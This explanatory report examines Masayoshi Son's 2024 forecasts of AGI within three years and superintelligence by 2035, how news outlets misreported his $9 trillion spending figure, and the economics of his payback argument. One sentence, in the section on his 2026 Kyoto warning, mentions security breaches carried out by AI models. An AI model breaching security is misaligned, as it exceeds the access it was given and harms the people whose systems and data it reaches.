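# Masayoshi Son's October 2024 forecasts: AGI within three years, superintelligence by 2035

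## What did Son say in Riyadh, and what did he say elsewhere?

Masayoshi Son is the founder, chairman and chief executive of SoftBank Group Corp., a Japanese investment holding company. In Tokyo on 3 October 2024, he forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most kinds of mental work, within two to three years. In Riyadh on 29 October, he forecast artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 2035, and spoke of $9 trillion of spending. Retellings often place both forecasts in Riyadh, and some news outlets got the spending figure wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred.

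SoftBank Group owns stakes in technology companies, including the British chip designer Arm, which it bought in 2016 and still controls. SoftBank Corp. is a separate company, the group's telecoms subsidiary. Son, who was 67 when he gave the two speeches, made his fortune through early bets on the internet and mobile phones. GDN Online lists an early investment in the Chinese e-commerce firm Alibaba and bringing the iPhone to Japan among his successes, and the office-sharing company WeWork, which went bankrupt, among his failures.

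The Future Investment Initiative (FII) is an annual investment conference in Riyadh. Its organiser, the FII Institute, is a nonprofit foundation backed by the Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund (Brady and Abrams, *Nvidia*, Fortune, 2024). The eighth meeting ran from 29 to 31 October 2024 and had more than 600 speakers, by the organiser's count (FII Institute, *FII8 Executive Report*, 2024). Son already had ties to the PIF, which had put 45 billion dollars into his first Vision Fund, a large fund for technology start-ups (Bridge, *SoftBank's Son says artificial super intelligence to exist by 2035*, Reuters).

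### The conversation with Richard Quest

The FII Institute (2024) scheduled Son for a session called "Titan of Industry" on the afternoon of Tuesday 29 October. The CNN anchor Richard Quest interviewed him.

The longest account is the transcript in *Super AI will be 10,000 times smarter than the human brain!* (2024), from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. It is an edited text that was translated from English into Chinese and back, which introduced errors. In the FII Institute's account, Son was saving his funds "so I can make the next big move", but in the transcript he is saving so that someone named Max can go forward. The transcript also lacks remarks that reporters took down in Riyadh. It is a fair guide to the order of topics and the gist of the answers, but the English-language reports are safer for Son's own words. The FII Institute links to a YouTube recording of the session,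 but the reconstruction below relies only on written accounts and has not been checked against the video.

Quest began by asking whether superintelligence still fascinated Son. Son replied that he was focused on nothing else. "That will change mankind's future forever," he said, in the words that Bloomberg's *Softbank's Son Says Nvidia Is Undervalued as Super AI Looms* (2024) took down. Quest then asked how AGI and ASI differ. AGI, Son answered, is equal to the human brain. With ASI one first has to settle how super "super" is, ten times or a hundred times, and Son's own choice was 10,000 times smarter than the human brain. He expected it by 2035. (He had drawn the line for AGI elsewhere only four months before.)

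Son said that a superintelligence without regulation could be very dangerous, and he compared it with the car, which does a lot of good but which governments still regulate. Quest objected that a country, or someone acting alone, might set out to build AI that harms others. Son replied that perhaps one person in a hundred is bad, and that bad people may well try to misuse AI, but that they could not raise the hundreds of billions of dollars a superintelligence would cost to build. Asia Business Outlook, in a separate paraphrase of the session, reports the same argument with nearly the same numbers.

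Quest reminded Son that he had once admitted to running out of money. Son said he was saving for his next move but declined to say what it would be. He said that Arm's designs were in almost every mobile phone chip, and he also spoke about robots. The transcript has a gap here, but Semafor's *SoftBank's Son gives a cryptic update on Saudi robot factory* (2024) reports that SoftBank and Alat, a company owned by the PIF, planned to open the first factory of a 150-million-dollar robot venture in Saudi Arabia that December. Son looked forward to an end to labour and suffering: "We should let the robots do the work." He also recalled the dot-com crash, when his company lost 99 per cent of its value, and argued that the internet had nonetheless grown far bigger afterwards than it was in 2000.

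Quest next raised the suspicion that investors were paying too much for Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, then worth more than 3 trillion dollars. "I think Nvidia is undervalued because the future is much bigger," Son said, as quoted in Business Insider's *Nvidia stock is undervalued* (2024). For argument's sake, he took what he called the view of the most negative critics, that only 5 per cent of the promise would come true in ten years, and weighed that against the resources required. He estimated these at 400 gigawatts of data centre power (a gigawatt is one billion watts), 200 million chips and 9 trillion dollars of cumulative capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, chips and power supply). "$9 trillion is not too big, maybe too small," he told Quest. Vulcan Post also quotes him calling it "small money".

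Near the end, Quest asked an AI on the stage whether Son was a master investor. It said yes, citing Alibaba, but added that some of his other investments had done less well.

### The AGI forecast came from Tokyo

Son does not give a date for AGI in any of these accounts. Other speakers at the conference did, according to the FII Institute. Dan Schulman of the investment firm Valor Capital Group expected AGI in three to five years. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, thought it was conceivable within about five years. Elon Musk, appearing by video, said AI might be able to do anything any human can within a year or two.

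Son gave his own date for AGI at SoftBank World, a yearly event for business customers, which took place on 3 and 4 October according to SoftBank Group's page for *Masayoshi Son's Keynote in SoftBank World 2024* (2024). Bloomberg's *SoftBank's Son Sees AI Running Households in a Few Years* reported that in his keynote on 3 October, he moved up his expectation for AGI to within the next two to three years. Much of the speech was about nearer-term developments. He described software agents that would do a family's shopping, call the doctor and tutor the children. He also praised o1, OpenAI's newest model at the time. He had tried to stump it with hard questions, and it had answered them well within 45 seconds.

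Bloomberg paraphrased Son's AGI forecast, and SoftBank's page for the keynote has no text of the speech, so the figure of two to three years is a reporter's summary of what he said. There is no particular reason to doubt it, but it is slightly less well supported than the Riyadh forecast, which several outlets reported independently on the same day.

He seems to have forecast superintelligence in Tokyo as well. A post on StartupTalky, apparently a copy of SoftBank's own publicity, quotes him as expecting ASI "within the next 10 years". The post is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with other reports. AI News (2024) reported that at SoftBank's annual meeting on 21 June, Son had already named 2035 as the year when AI might be 10,000 times smarter than humans. That October, Junichi Miyakawa, who runs the telecoms subsidiary, also expected AGI within a few years and thought ASI possible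 within ten (SoftBank, 2024).

AGI within three years and ASI by 2035 is a fair summary of Son's position in October 2024, but only the ASI date came up in the Riyadh session.

Techzine's *Nine trillion dollar investment in 'Super-AI' isn't that much, says SoftBank CEO* also confused the two forecasts, but in a different way. It ended by wrongly stating that Son had quietly postponed AGI from three years away to 2035. The 2035 date was for ASI, as Techzine's own opening sentence made clear, and Son had been using it since June. In the English quotation that Vulcan Post printed, Son mentions AGI and ASI together, followed by "in 10 years", while describing what the sceptics think. A listener who missed that he was describing their view could mistake this for a new date for AGI.

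### From 900 billion to 900 trillion

News outlets reported Son's $9 trillion figure less accurately than his dates, printing four versions of it within about two days of the session. Bridge wrote for Reuters that generative AI would require $900 trillion of cumulative capital expenditure, roughly eight times the world's annual economic output. The Edge Malaysia ran the Reuters story and converted the figure to 3.9 quadrillion ringgit. Zhitong's *SoftBank's Son Masayoshi* (2024), a Chinese financial report, gave $90 trillion. Wallstreetcn printed $900 billion in its headline and $9 trillion in the transcript below. Chinese counts large numbers in units of ten thousand and a hundred million, which may explain the errors in the two Chinese reports, but not the one in the Reuters story.

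The correct figure is almost certainly 9 trillion. The conference organiser gave that number in its own report, as did Business Insider, Techzine and Vulcan Post, all writing in English. Reuters does not appear to have issued a correction. The copy of its story in the Malaysian newspaper The Star has no correction notice, and no corrected version has come to light. Because newspapers reprint Reuters widely, someone looking up Son's forecast today can still find the Reuters figure of 900 trillion and trust it as coming from a reputable source.

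Bloomberg reported that ASI would need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and left out the $9 trillion, so someone who read only that story would think Son's estimate was a small fraction of the figure he gave on stage. In the transcript, the hundreds of billions come up in the exchange about bad actors, as the amount a single builder of a superintelligence would have to find. The $9 trillion comes later, in the exchange about Nvidia, and covers spending by all companies over the years. The FII Institute describes the $9 trillion as what generative AI will require, while Business Insider describes it as the cost of getting to ASI. Son seems not to have separated the two goals.

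Sources disagree on how much money Son said he was setting aside. Investing.com's *NVIDIA is 'undervalued' amid artificial super intelligence race* (2024) and Asia Business Outlook both report tens of billions of dollars. The Wallstreetcn transcript has hundreds of billions, and Zhitong gives both amounts in one article. Tens of billions is the better figure to use because it is better attested and the transcript is of poor quality.

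### Bad actors, and the warning in Kyoto

Son's reassurance about bad actors is weaker than it may have sounded on stage. If a superintelligence costs hundreds of billions of dollars to build, the price shuts out criminals and lone fanatics for as long as it stays that high, but not governments. Quest had asked about countries as well as individuals, and in the transcript Son replies only about individuals. Techzine remarked that only a handful of countries could afford the 9 trillion, which means that some could. Son's argument also covers only the building of a system. A thief who copies a finished one, or a customer who misuses it, pays far less than it cost to build. His comparison with cars shows that useful things can need regulation, but in the published accounts he names no rule he would want and nobody to enforce it.

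Son returned to the subject two years later, on 4 October 2026, when he spoke alongside the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios at an event in Kyoto on the margins of the Science and Technology in Society forum. According to Constantin (2026), in *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands*, he said that superintelligence in the wrong hands could become "super dangerous" and that countries would have to build trust to control the threat. "We don't have any more luxury of having human fight against human," he said. According to a Chinese report of the speech, 卜 (Bu), *一向力挺AI的孙正义突然警告*, he described the threat from powerful AI models as graver than conflicts between people.

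According to Constantin, Bloomberg called the warning uncharacteristic and connected it with a run of security breaches by AI models in the preceding months. It did stand out, since Son had spent much of 2026 calling talk of an AI bubble absurd. But he had already told Quest much the same about the danger in Riyadh. His ideas about how to keep people safe had changed. In 2024 he relied on regulation and on bad people being too poor to afford the technology. In Kyoto he talked about relations between states, a part of Quest's question he had passed over, and neither report of the speech mentions him repeating the claim that bad people could not afford it.

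## What did Son mean by AGI and ASI, and have his dates held up?

Since at least 2017, Son has been predicting when machines will become smarter than humans. His predicted dates have become earlier, and his definition of AGI has become less demanding. Whether his October 2024 forecast is coming true depends on which of his definitions is used.

### The dates and the definitions

In February 2017 Son told the Mobile World Congress, the telecoms industry's yearly conference in Barcelona, that computers would pass human intelligence within three decades. By then a computer would have an IQ 1,000 times the average person's, as Pressman (2017) reported in *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*. Son said even a pair of sneakers would have more computing power than a person.

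Son first put a date on AGI at SoftBank World in October 2023. Reuters reported his prediction that AGI would come within ten years and be ten times as intelligent as all human beings combined. In the same speech he introduced the term ASI, for AI that would take 20 years and surpass human intelligence by a factor of 10,000. *Softbank's CEO says you'll end up like a mindless goldfish* (Taylor, 2023) gives an earlier date from the speech, 2030, for AI ten times as intelligent as all of humanity. Son was not alone in expecting AGI within a decade, though he thought he was. Taylor's article mentions Elon Musk's warning that AI could be vastly smarter than any human as early as 2025.

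By 21 June 2024, Son was no longer comparing AGI with humanity as a whole. He told his shareholders that AGI would match the smartest humans or exceed them by up to ten times, and might arrive in three to five years. The wording comes from a translated transcript, Wallstreetcn's *Masayoshi Son SoftBank Shareholders Meeting Latest Speech* (2024), but Quartz reported the same dates and the same multiple. Son was vaguer in his written message to shareholders of the same date, *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity* (2024), where he expected AGI "in less than ten years" and ASI "in about ten years".

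In his Tokyo speech of October 2024, Son also predicted AI well beyond human ability within a decade, as Hemmadi (2024) confirms in *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says human-level AI is a few years away*. On 3 February 2025, at a conference with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Son said that AGI would arrive in much less than two years. Large Japanese companies would get it first, according to Axios' *OpenAI and SoftBank partner to push AGI and agents* (2025).

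In his latest revision, Son told CNBC that superintelligence was coming within two years, in an interview that 凤凰网科技's *“超级智能”两年内到来* (2026) dates to 1 June 2026. He also said he had privately expected it within four years even when he said ten in public, and had given the longer figure so as not to shock people (Quartz, 2026).

In the table, the calendar dates count forward from the day Son spoke or wrote.

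| When | What AGI had to be | AGI due | What ASI had to be | ASI due | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | (a computer with 1,000 times the average IQ) | by 2047 | – | – | Pressman |
| October 2023 | ten times all human intelligence combined | by 2033, or by 2030 | 10,000 times human intelligence | 2043 | Reuters; Taylor |
| June 2024, speech | one to ten times the smartest humans | mid-2027 to mid-2029 | 10,000 times human intelligence | by 2035 | Wallstreetcn; AI News |
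| June 2024, written message | as great as a human genius | before mid-2034 | 10,000 times human intelligence | about 2034 | Son |
| October 2024 | equal to the human brain | October 2026 to October 2027 | 10,000 times the human brain | by 2035 | Bloomberg; Wallstreetcn |
| February 2025 | no new definition | well before February 2027 | – | – | Axios |
| June 2026 | no new definition | – | 10,000 times a human | by mid-2028 | Quartz; The Standard |

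If Son's account of his private opinion is right, his date for ASI never changed, because four years from mid-2024 and two years from June 2026 both end in mid-2028. Nobody can check his account, and it is somewhat at odds with the window of 2027 to 2029 he gave shareholders in June 2024 for human-level AI. The superintelligence he privately expected would have arrived in the middle of that window.

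### A lower bar for AGI

Taken literally, Son's definitions lowered the bar for AGI by a factor of about 80 billion in thirteen months, from ten times the intelligence of eight billion people to that of one person. Intelligence does not add up across people, so the number only indicates how different the two definitions are. A machine that meets the 2024 definition could hold down a job, but it would not have to outthink every university, company and government on Earth together, as the 2023 definition requires.

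Son's expectations of AGI shrank accordingly. In October 2023 he predicted that by 2030 all vehicles would be self-driving and AI would make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Eight months later he wrote that AGI would bring "no dramatic changes in our way of life" as long as it stayed within human norms. He now expected the great benefits, such as preventing cancer and strokes, to come only from ASI.

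A charitable explanation is that Son's 2023 definition of AGI was peculiar to him, and that by the end of 2024 he was using the term much as others in the industry do. That made his forecast easier to compare with theirs. It also means that his AGI date did not simply move from 2033 to 2027, because the two dates refer to different kinds of system.

Son's factor of 10,000 for ASI has stayed mostly the same, but what he multiplies by it has become smaller. In 2023 it must have been the intelligence of humanity as a whole, since otherwise ASI would have been far less intelligent than AGI. In June 2024 it was the most intelligent person on the planet, according to Fortune (2024). In Riyadh it was the human brain, and in The Standard's report of the June 2026 shareholder meeting it was "a human". The factor itself also varied in June 2024, when Son at one point said "100 times or even 10,000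 times", in the translated transcript, before settling on the larger number.

In his written message of 24 June 2026, *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider*, Son (2026) gives neither the number nor a date. He says only that ASI will "far surpass human intelligence", and adds the moral condition that it must be "guided by wisdom" and work in harmony with human reason and morality. This condition makes ASI even harder to recognise. An extremely capable system controlled by a criminal would presumably not qualify, though in Riyadh he had spoken of superintelligence as something bad people might try to misuse.

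### How AGI was supposed to become ASI

Son did propose a mechanism. His June 2024 message describes ASI as the culmination of "a network of AGI models stimulating each other" so that their evolution accelerates. He seems to mean that developers would first build AGI, which would improve AI faster than people could because it is smarter than they are. Many such systems would then share what they have learned, each advance would help the others make the next, and the process would end in something far beyond any single system. Quartz's report of the shareholder meeting adds that the models would work together like neurons in a human brain.

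The idea that a network of AI systems could be superintelligent is respectable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), uses the term "collective superintelligence" for a system of many lesser minds whose joint performance vastly exceeds anything existing. But Son doesn't explain why such a network would produce an intelligence explosion. Eight billion human brains already stimulate one another, and the resulting science and industry took centuries to develop. AI systems might do better because developers can copy them, run them fast and pass on what one has learned to all the rest. Son would need some such argument, and a further one to explain why the explosion should reach 10,000 times human intelligence rather than 50 or a million.

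Son's change of definition also weakened his explanation of how AGI would accelerate evolution. In his June 2024 speech, he said AGI drives evolution "because it is smarter than humans". If AGI only equals the human brain, as he told Quest four months later, that reason no longer applies, and the acceleration has to come from numbers and speed alone.

By June 2026 Son was describing a simpler route, in which each model designs the next. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. He said Altman and OpenAI's engineers had told him that "a model is designing" a future model, and that people would soon not be smart enough to do that work. OpenAI declined to comment on unreleased models but pointed to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026 whose early versions had helped debug its own training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. Its competitor Anthropic reported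 that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, but said that AI was not yet designing its own successors unaided.

This version has much better evidence than the idea of a network of AGIs had in 2024, because AI visibly does a good part of the work of making AI. People still choose the goals and fix what goes wrong. Griffin (2026), in *AI is designing OpenAI's next AI model*, notes that it is unclear whether Son meant full, unaided self-improvement.

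### Ten thousand times what?

No scale exists on which one mind could measure 10,000 times another. IQ, which Son used in 2017, doesn't work because a score only shows where a person ranks among other people. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. Someone who scores 140 is rarer than someone who scores 70, but is not twice as intelligent in any defined sense, and a score 1,000 times the average has no meaning. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. His definition is vague about the size of the gap, but one could look for such performance domain by domain.

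Some things that resemble intelligence, such as speed, do have units. Bostrom also uses a factor of 10,000, suggesting that a simulated brain running that much faster than a living one could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Son seems to have meant more than speed. He applies his factor to something countable only for road safety, writing that ASI could cut traffic accidents to a ten-thousandth of today's level. The World Health Organization puts road deaths at about 1.2 million a year, so the same reduction in deaths would leave around 120. The prediction is clear, but whether it comes true would depend on roads, vehicles and laws as much as on intelligence.

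If the ratio did mean something, it would imply a rate of progress, though the arithmetic here is not Son's. Ten thousand is about 13.3 doublings. From the Riyadh session to the start of 2035 is 122 months, so AI that equalled a human in October 2024 would have to double its intelligence about every nine months. Son did not think AI had reached that level in 2024. Counting from his own AGI window, the doublings would have to come every six and a half to seven and a half months. The June 2026 forecast, with human level as the starting point, would require each doubling to take less than two months.

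Son does not appear to expect that pace. In the same CNBC interview, he said that in the next couple of years AI would be smarter than humans in 70 to 80 per cent of subjects, and in those "may be 10 times smarter than average people". Griffin quotes the remark in full, and IT之家's *软银孙正义：OpenAI正用AI设计AI模型，ASI未来2年到来* (2026) credits the percentages to CNBC. In June 2024, he used "AGI" to mean AI ten times smarter than the average person. His ASI would be a thousand times smarter than that, yet he gave both much the same date.

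Son came closest to a physical measure in Tokyo in October 2024. He said the human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and that this number will not change "even in 1,000 years", Bloomberg reported. He called an AI model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, "the equivalent to these synapses" and said they are growing very fast. If they keep growing, they will eventually outnumber the brain's synapses, which may be why the argument appeals to him.

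The point at which parameter counts match synapse counts would not tell us much, because a synapse is a living junction whose behaviour depends on timing and chemistry, while a parameter is a single number. Models also became useful long before the counts met. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta published in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters, about one 250th of Son's figure for the brain. Extending his comparison to ASI, again only as an illustration, would require 10,000 times 100 trillion parameters, or 10^18.

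Ability also does not rise in proportion to size. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured how a model's error in predicting text falls as the model grows. When data and training are not the bottleneck, the error L follows the number of parameters N roughly as L ∝ N^(−0.076). By that formula, a model with 10,000 times as many parameters has about half the error. Halving the error may bring striking new abilities, but the formula does not show a 10,000-fold gain. Two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model with 70 billion parameters on more text than an older model four times its size, and the smaller model performed better.

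### Has AGI arrived?

On 3 October 2024, Son forecast AGI within two to three years. That period ends between October 2026 and October 2027, so he has not yet missed it. His bolder forecast of February 2025, "much sooner than two years", is holding up less well because it requires AGI to be here already.

The best evidence in Son's favor comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026) that this is half of a Millennium Prize problem and that a committee of outside experts accepted the proof. In November AI solved what Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), calls the two big open problems in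 optimization. The same month, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics.

The evidence from ordinary paid work is more mixed, because AI agents have improved greatly but the best one still falls short on most projects in one test. The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5 per cent of projects. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

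AI falls far short of Son's October 2023 definition, ten times as intelligent as humanity, because it fails at more than half of a set of freelance jobs. His June 2024 definition, a human genius, is harder to apply. AI has met it in mathematics, where it solved problems that had defeated the best people in the field for decades. Geniuses are usually specialists, so Son could claim success if he meant an Einstein who could do nothing else especially well. But he described AGI as general, and the evidence for genius-level AI is much weaker outside mathematics and a few neighbouring fields.

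Son's October 2024 definition, "equal to the human brain", falls between these. He gave it in Riyadh, almost four weeks after the Tokyo forecast, so he may have had the genius in mind when he named the date. The index is too strict a test of this definition in one respect, because each project is judged against a specialist's work and no single person could match them all. An average adult would probably score far below 41 per cent. But the index is right to require whole pieces of work rather than answers to questions, because people with ordinary brains do finish such work once they have learned the trade.

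*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, gives a more exact definition than Son's. It defines AGI as an AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten equally weighted abilities, including mathematics, reading and writing, visual processing and storing long-term memories. A high score in one ability cannot make up for failure in another. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) a little under 60. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories, which suggests where the remaining gap may lie. Those scores are old by the field's standards, but the method can clearly show that a system is not AGI, which none of Son's definitions can do.

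The October 2024 forecast looks close to right on its own loose terms, though not yet fulfilled. AI is better than most people at answering most questions that have a definite answer, but it does not yet do most jobs as well as the people who do them for a living. If the index keeps rising at close to its recent rate, AI could reach that level before October 2027.

In June 2026 Son told CNBC that he used ChatGPT for two to three hours a day and found it smarter than himself in "most subjects". CEOInterviews' unsigned profile, *Masayoshi Son on AI impact*, attributes to him the stronger claim that ChatGPT is past AGI in many subjects, but it gives no quotation, and the news reports of the interview contain no such remark. He was still judging AI by his own use of it, much as he had in October 2024, when he asked OpenAI's o1 how to build his savings up to 100 million yen and how to extend the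 range of electric-car batteries. He also expected AI to surpass humans in 70 to 80 per cent of subjects in a couple of years, which implies that it had not done so by mid-2026.

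## Does the 9 trillion dollar argument work?

Son was right to say in Riyadh that $9 trillion would not be too much for the AI industry to spend, and the figure now looks low. His argument that the industry would earn the money back is much weaker. He counts everything AI adds to the world economy as if the companies building AI would collect all of it. Their return depends mostly on how much of that value they can charge for.

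### The price of a gigawatt

Son's figures of 400 gigawatts, 200 million chips and $9 trillion come to $45,000 and 2 kilowatts per chip, and $22.5 billion per gigawatt. (The $900 trillion in the Reuters story would come to $4.5 million per chip.) The $9 trillion has to pay for servers, networks, buildings and cooling as well as the chips, and Vulcan Post reports that Son also included power generation.

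Son's figure of 2 kilowatts per chip is about right, but his budget is too low by Bernstein's estimates. In late 2025 the investment research firm estimated that a gigawatt of data center capacity cost about $35 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). It put the cost of one rack of Nvidia's GB200 system, which holds 72 chips, at $5.9 million including its share of the building. Those estimates imply 2.3 kilowatts and $82,000 per chip. Son allowed little more than half that amount of money per chip.

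Most other estimates are higher than Bernstein's. The research group Epoch AI tracks data centres using satellite images and permits. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the cost at about $44 billion per gigawatt of power reaching the servers, or about $30 billion per gigawatt drawn by the whole site, including cooling and other overheads. In June 2026 the chairman of Foxconn, which assembles Nvidia's servers, expected a gigawatt to cost up to $47 billion with Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

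| Whose figure | Cost per gigawatt | Cost of 400 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Son, October 2024 | $22.5 billion | $9 trillion |
| Epoch AI, 2025 (whole site's power) | about $30 billion | $12 trillion |
| Bernstein, 2025 | $35 billion | $14 trillion |
| Epoch AI, 2025 (servers' power) | $44 billion | $17.6 trillion |
| Foxconn, 2026 | up to $47 billion | up to $18.8 trillion |
| Nvidia, 2025 | $50–60 billion | $20–24 trillion |

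Son's own later project points the same way. In June 2026 he announced 5 gigawatts of data centres in France for 75 billion euros, about $87 billion according to NDTV. That price leaves out the chips, as he explained in *President Macron and SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son Deliver Joint Statement in Paris* (2026). The sites alone therefore cost about $17 billion per gigawatt. Had he budgeted that in Riyadh, he would have had some $10,000 left for each chip, at a time when Nvidia's cost $30,000 to $40,000. (The Paris transcript also has him putting the total with chips near $750 billion. That is so far above every other estimate that the transcriber probably misheard him.)

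Son allowed for a higher total, so the shortfall does not refute him. A gigawatt also powers more computing every year. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026 (*Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*) that the newest chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. If superintelligence needs a fixed amount of computing, the power and money it takes will depend on when somebody builds it. Son does not explain in any of the published accounts why it should take 400 gigawatts.

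### More power than the United States?

In Wallstreetcn's transcript, Son wrongly describes 400 gigawatts as "larger than the total power of the United States". Running all year, his data centres would use about 3,500 terawatt-hours (400 gigawatts times 8,760 hours). That is 79 per cent of the 4,429 terawatt-hours that American power plants generated in 2025, according to EIA's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*. If those plants all ran at once, they could produce 1,281 gigawatts, more than three times his figure.

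Data centres do not run at full capacity all the time either. Epoch AI assumes 71 per cent utilisation in a 2026 cost model, which would reduce the yearly total to about 2,500 terawatt-hours. Techzine repeated Son's claim and confused it further by comparing gigawatts, a rate of use, with a year's production.

Four hundred gigawatts would still be an enormous amount of electricity. Epoch AI estimates that all the world's AI computing drew tens of gigawatts in July 2026. But Patel expects the industry to add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027, roughly 70 in 2028 and 90 to 100 in 2029. At that pace the world would reach 400 gigawatts around the end of 2030, well before 2035, Son's date for superintelligence. Patel is bullish, and he says several things could slow the build-out, including scarce credit and local bans on data centres.

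### From 5 per cent to a trillion dollars each

The Wallstreetcn transcript breaks off before the payback, but Vulcan Post gives the steps:

1. Son grants his harshest critics that in ten years AI will have changed only 5 per cent of the economy.
2. Five per cent of world output will by then be about $9 trillion a year.
3. The world therefore gets its $9 trillion back in a single year, and gains as much again every year after.
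4. About half of the $9 trillion is profit.
5. Four companies take most of the profit, about $1 trillion each.

Techzine has $1 trillion for the four together, but Vulcan Post's version fits the arithmetic, since $4 trillion is most of $4.5 trillion.

Son's figure for world output is sound. If $9 trillion is 5 per cent of world output, the total is $180 trillion. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) forecasts $158 trillion for 2031, including inflation. If output keeps growing at the rate the IMF expects for the years just before 2031, it will reach about $182 trillion in 2034.

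The 5 per cent is a less generous concession than Son made it sound. At 1 per cent, his calculation would give only $1.8 trillion a year. He also changed what the percentage measures. In the transcript it is first the share of AI's promise that proves useful, or the share of jobs AI replaces, but by the end of the calculation it is a share of world output. If AI takes over work that used to cost $9 trillion, the world gains the full $9 trillion only if the AI costs nothing and the people it replaces find equally valuable work.

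Even if the $9 trillion gain were real, AI companies would not keep all of it, because customers keep much of the value of what they buy. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators since the Second World War had kept only about 2.2 per cent of the gains from their innovations, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004). Nordhaus also gave an example similar to Son's, in which computing and the internet make up 5 per cent of the economy. If companies in that sector could keep 90 per cent of the gains from a burst of innovation, their value would rise by $6 trillion, which is close to what their shares gained between 1995 and 2000. If they kept only the usual share, their value would rise by $400 billion.

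Nordhaus's 2.2 per cent counts only profit above the normal return on capital, so it is not a forecast of AI companies' revenue. The companies could recover their investment while earning only a normal return. But at that historical rate, $9 trillion a year of gains would give the whole industry about $200 billion of extra profit, far less than a trillion dollars for each company.

The evidence from 2026 is better for Son. Patel reports that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million a year per megawatt of computing, which typically costs $10 to 15 million. Such margins are possible while few companies have the best models and computing is scarce. Patel thinks users still get most of the value, and says that Meta and the trading firm Jane Street make far more money from Anthropic's models than Anthropic does.

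Competition could erode Nvidia's profits. Vulcan Post pointed out in 2024 that Nvidia's rival AMD sold AI chips for around $15,000, about half Nvidia's price or less, and that OpenAI wanted to design its own. The article also counts Nvidia among Son's four winners, which counts some of the money twice because Nvidia's sales are other companies' capital expenditure. Spread over ten years, $9 trillion comes to $900 billion a year for chips, buildings and everything else, which is too little for anyone to make a trillion dollars of annual profit from. Nvidia could still have been undervalued, as Son was arguing, because it was then earning a little over $50 billion a year and had plenty of room to grow.

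Companies also have to spend the money years before they earn it back. If they borrowed $900 billion a year for ten years at 8 per cent, the rate Patel guesses Meta might be willing to pay, and earned nothing in the meantime, they would owe about $13 trillion at the end. They do earn some income along the way, but the spending is already straining free cash flow, the cash a company has left after capital expenditure. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion within a year, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). The combined figure for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft fell by 70 per cent, to $62 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

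### A worked example

Son's calculation of a one-year payback doesn't account for chips wearing out or becoming obsolete. In the third quarter of 2026, servers and networking equipment made up about 65 per cent of Google's spending on technical infrastructure. Google generally expects this equipment to last six years.

Suppose, in round numbers, that chips and the equipment around them make up 60 per cent of the $9 trillion and last five years. Replacing them would cost $5.4 trillion every five years, or about $1.1 trillion a year. Suppose also that Son's 50 per cent is what companies have left after running costs but before replacing any chips.

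If AI companies collect the full $9 trillion a year, they make a profit of $4.5 trillion, spend $1.1 trillion of it on new chips and keep $3.4 trillion. They recover the original investment in a little over two and a half years, which is slower than the one year Son predicted but would still be an excellent result.

If they collect only a fifth, they take in $1.8 trillion a year and, at a 50 per cent margin, make $0.9 trillion. That is about $200 billion less than the new chips cost each year, so they never recover the original $9 trillion, although their customers gain $7.2 trillion a year. The margin is probably too high in this case, because electricity alone would cost $520 billion at Foxconn's estimate of $1.3 billion per gigawatt.

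The companies would have to collect about 24 per cent of the value to keep replacing their chips, and 44 per cent to also repay the $9 trillion within ten years, before interest. If the 400 gigawatts cost $17.6 trillion, as Epoch AI's price for server power implies, they would need 47 per cent just to replace the chips. The result also depends on what Son meant by profit. If his 50 per cent profit is what remains after the cost of replacing worn-out chips, companies that collect a fifth of the value would make $0.9 trillion a year and recover their investment in ten years.

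As a separate check, Epoch AI's cost model estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year, including wear and the cost of capital, or $3.4 trillion for 400 gigawatts. Revenue of $9 trillion would easily cover that, but companies that collect only a fifth of that revenue, $1.8 trillion, could not. The yearly cost falls to $2.8 trillion if the equipment lasts seven years, which is still more than those companies collect, and rises to $5.2 trillion if it lasts only three.

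### Spending so far

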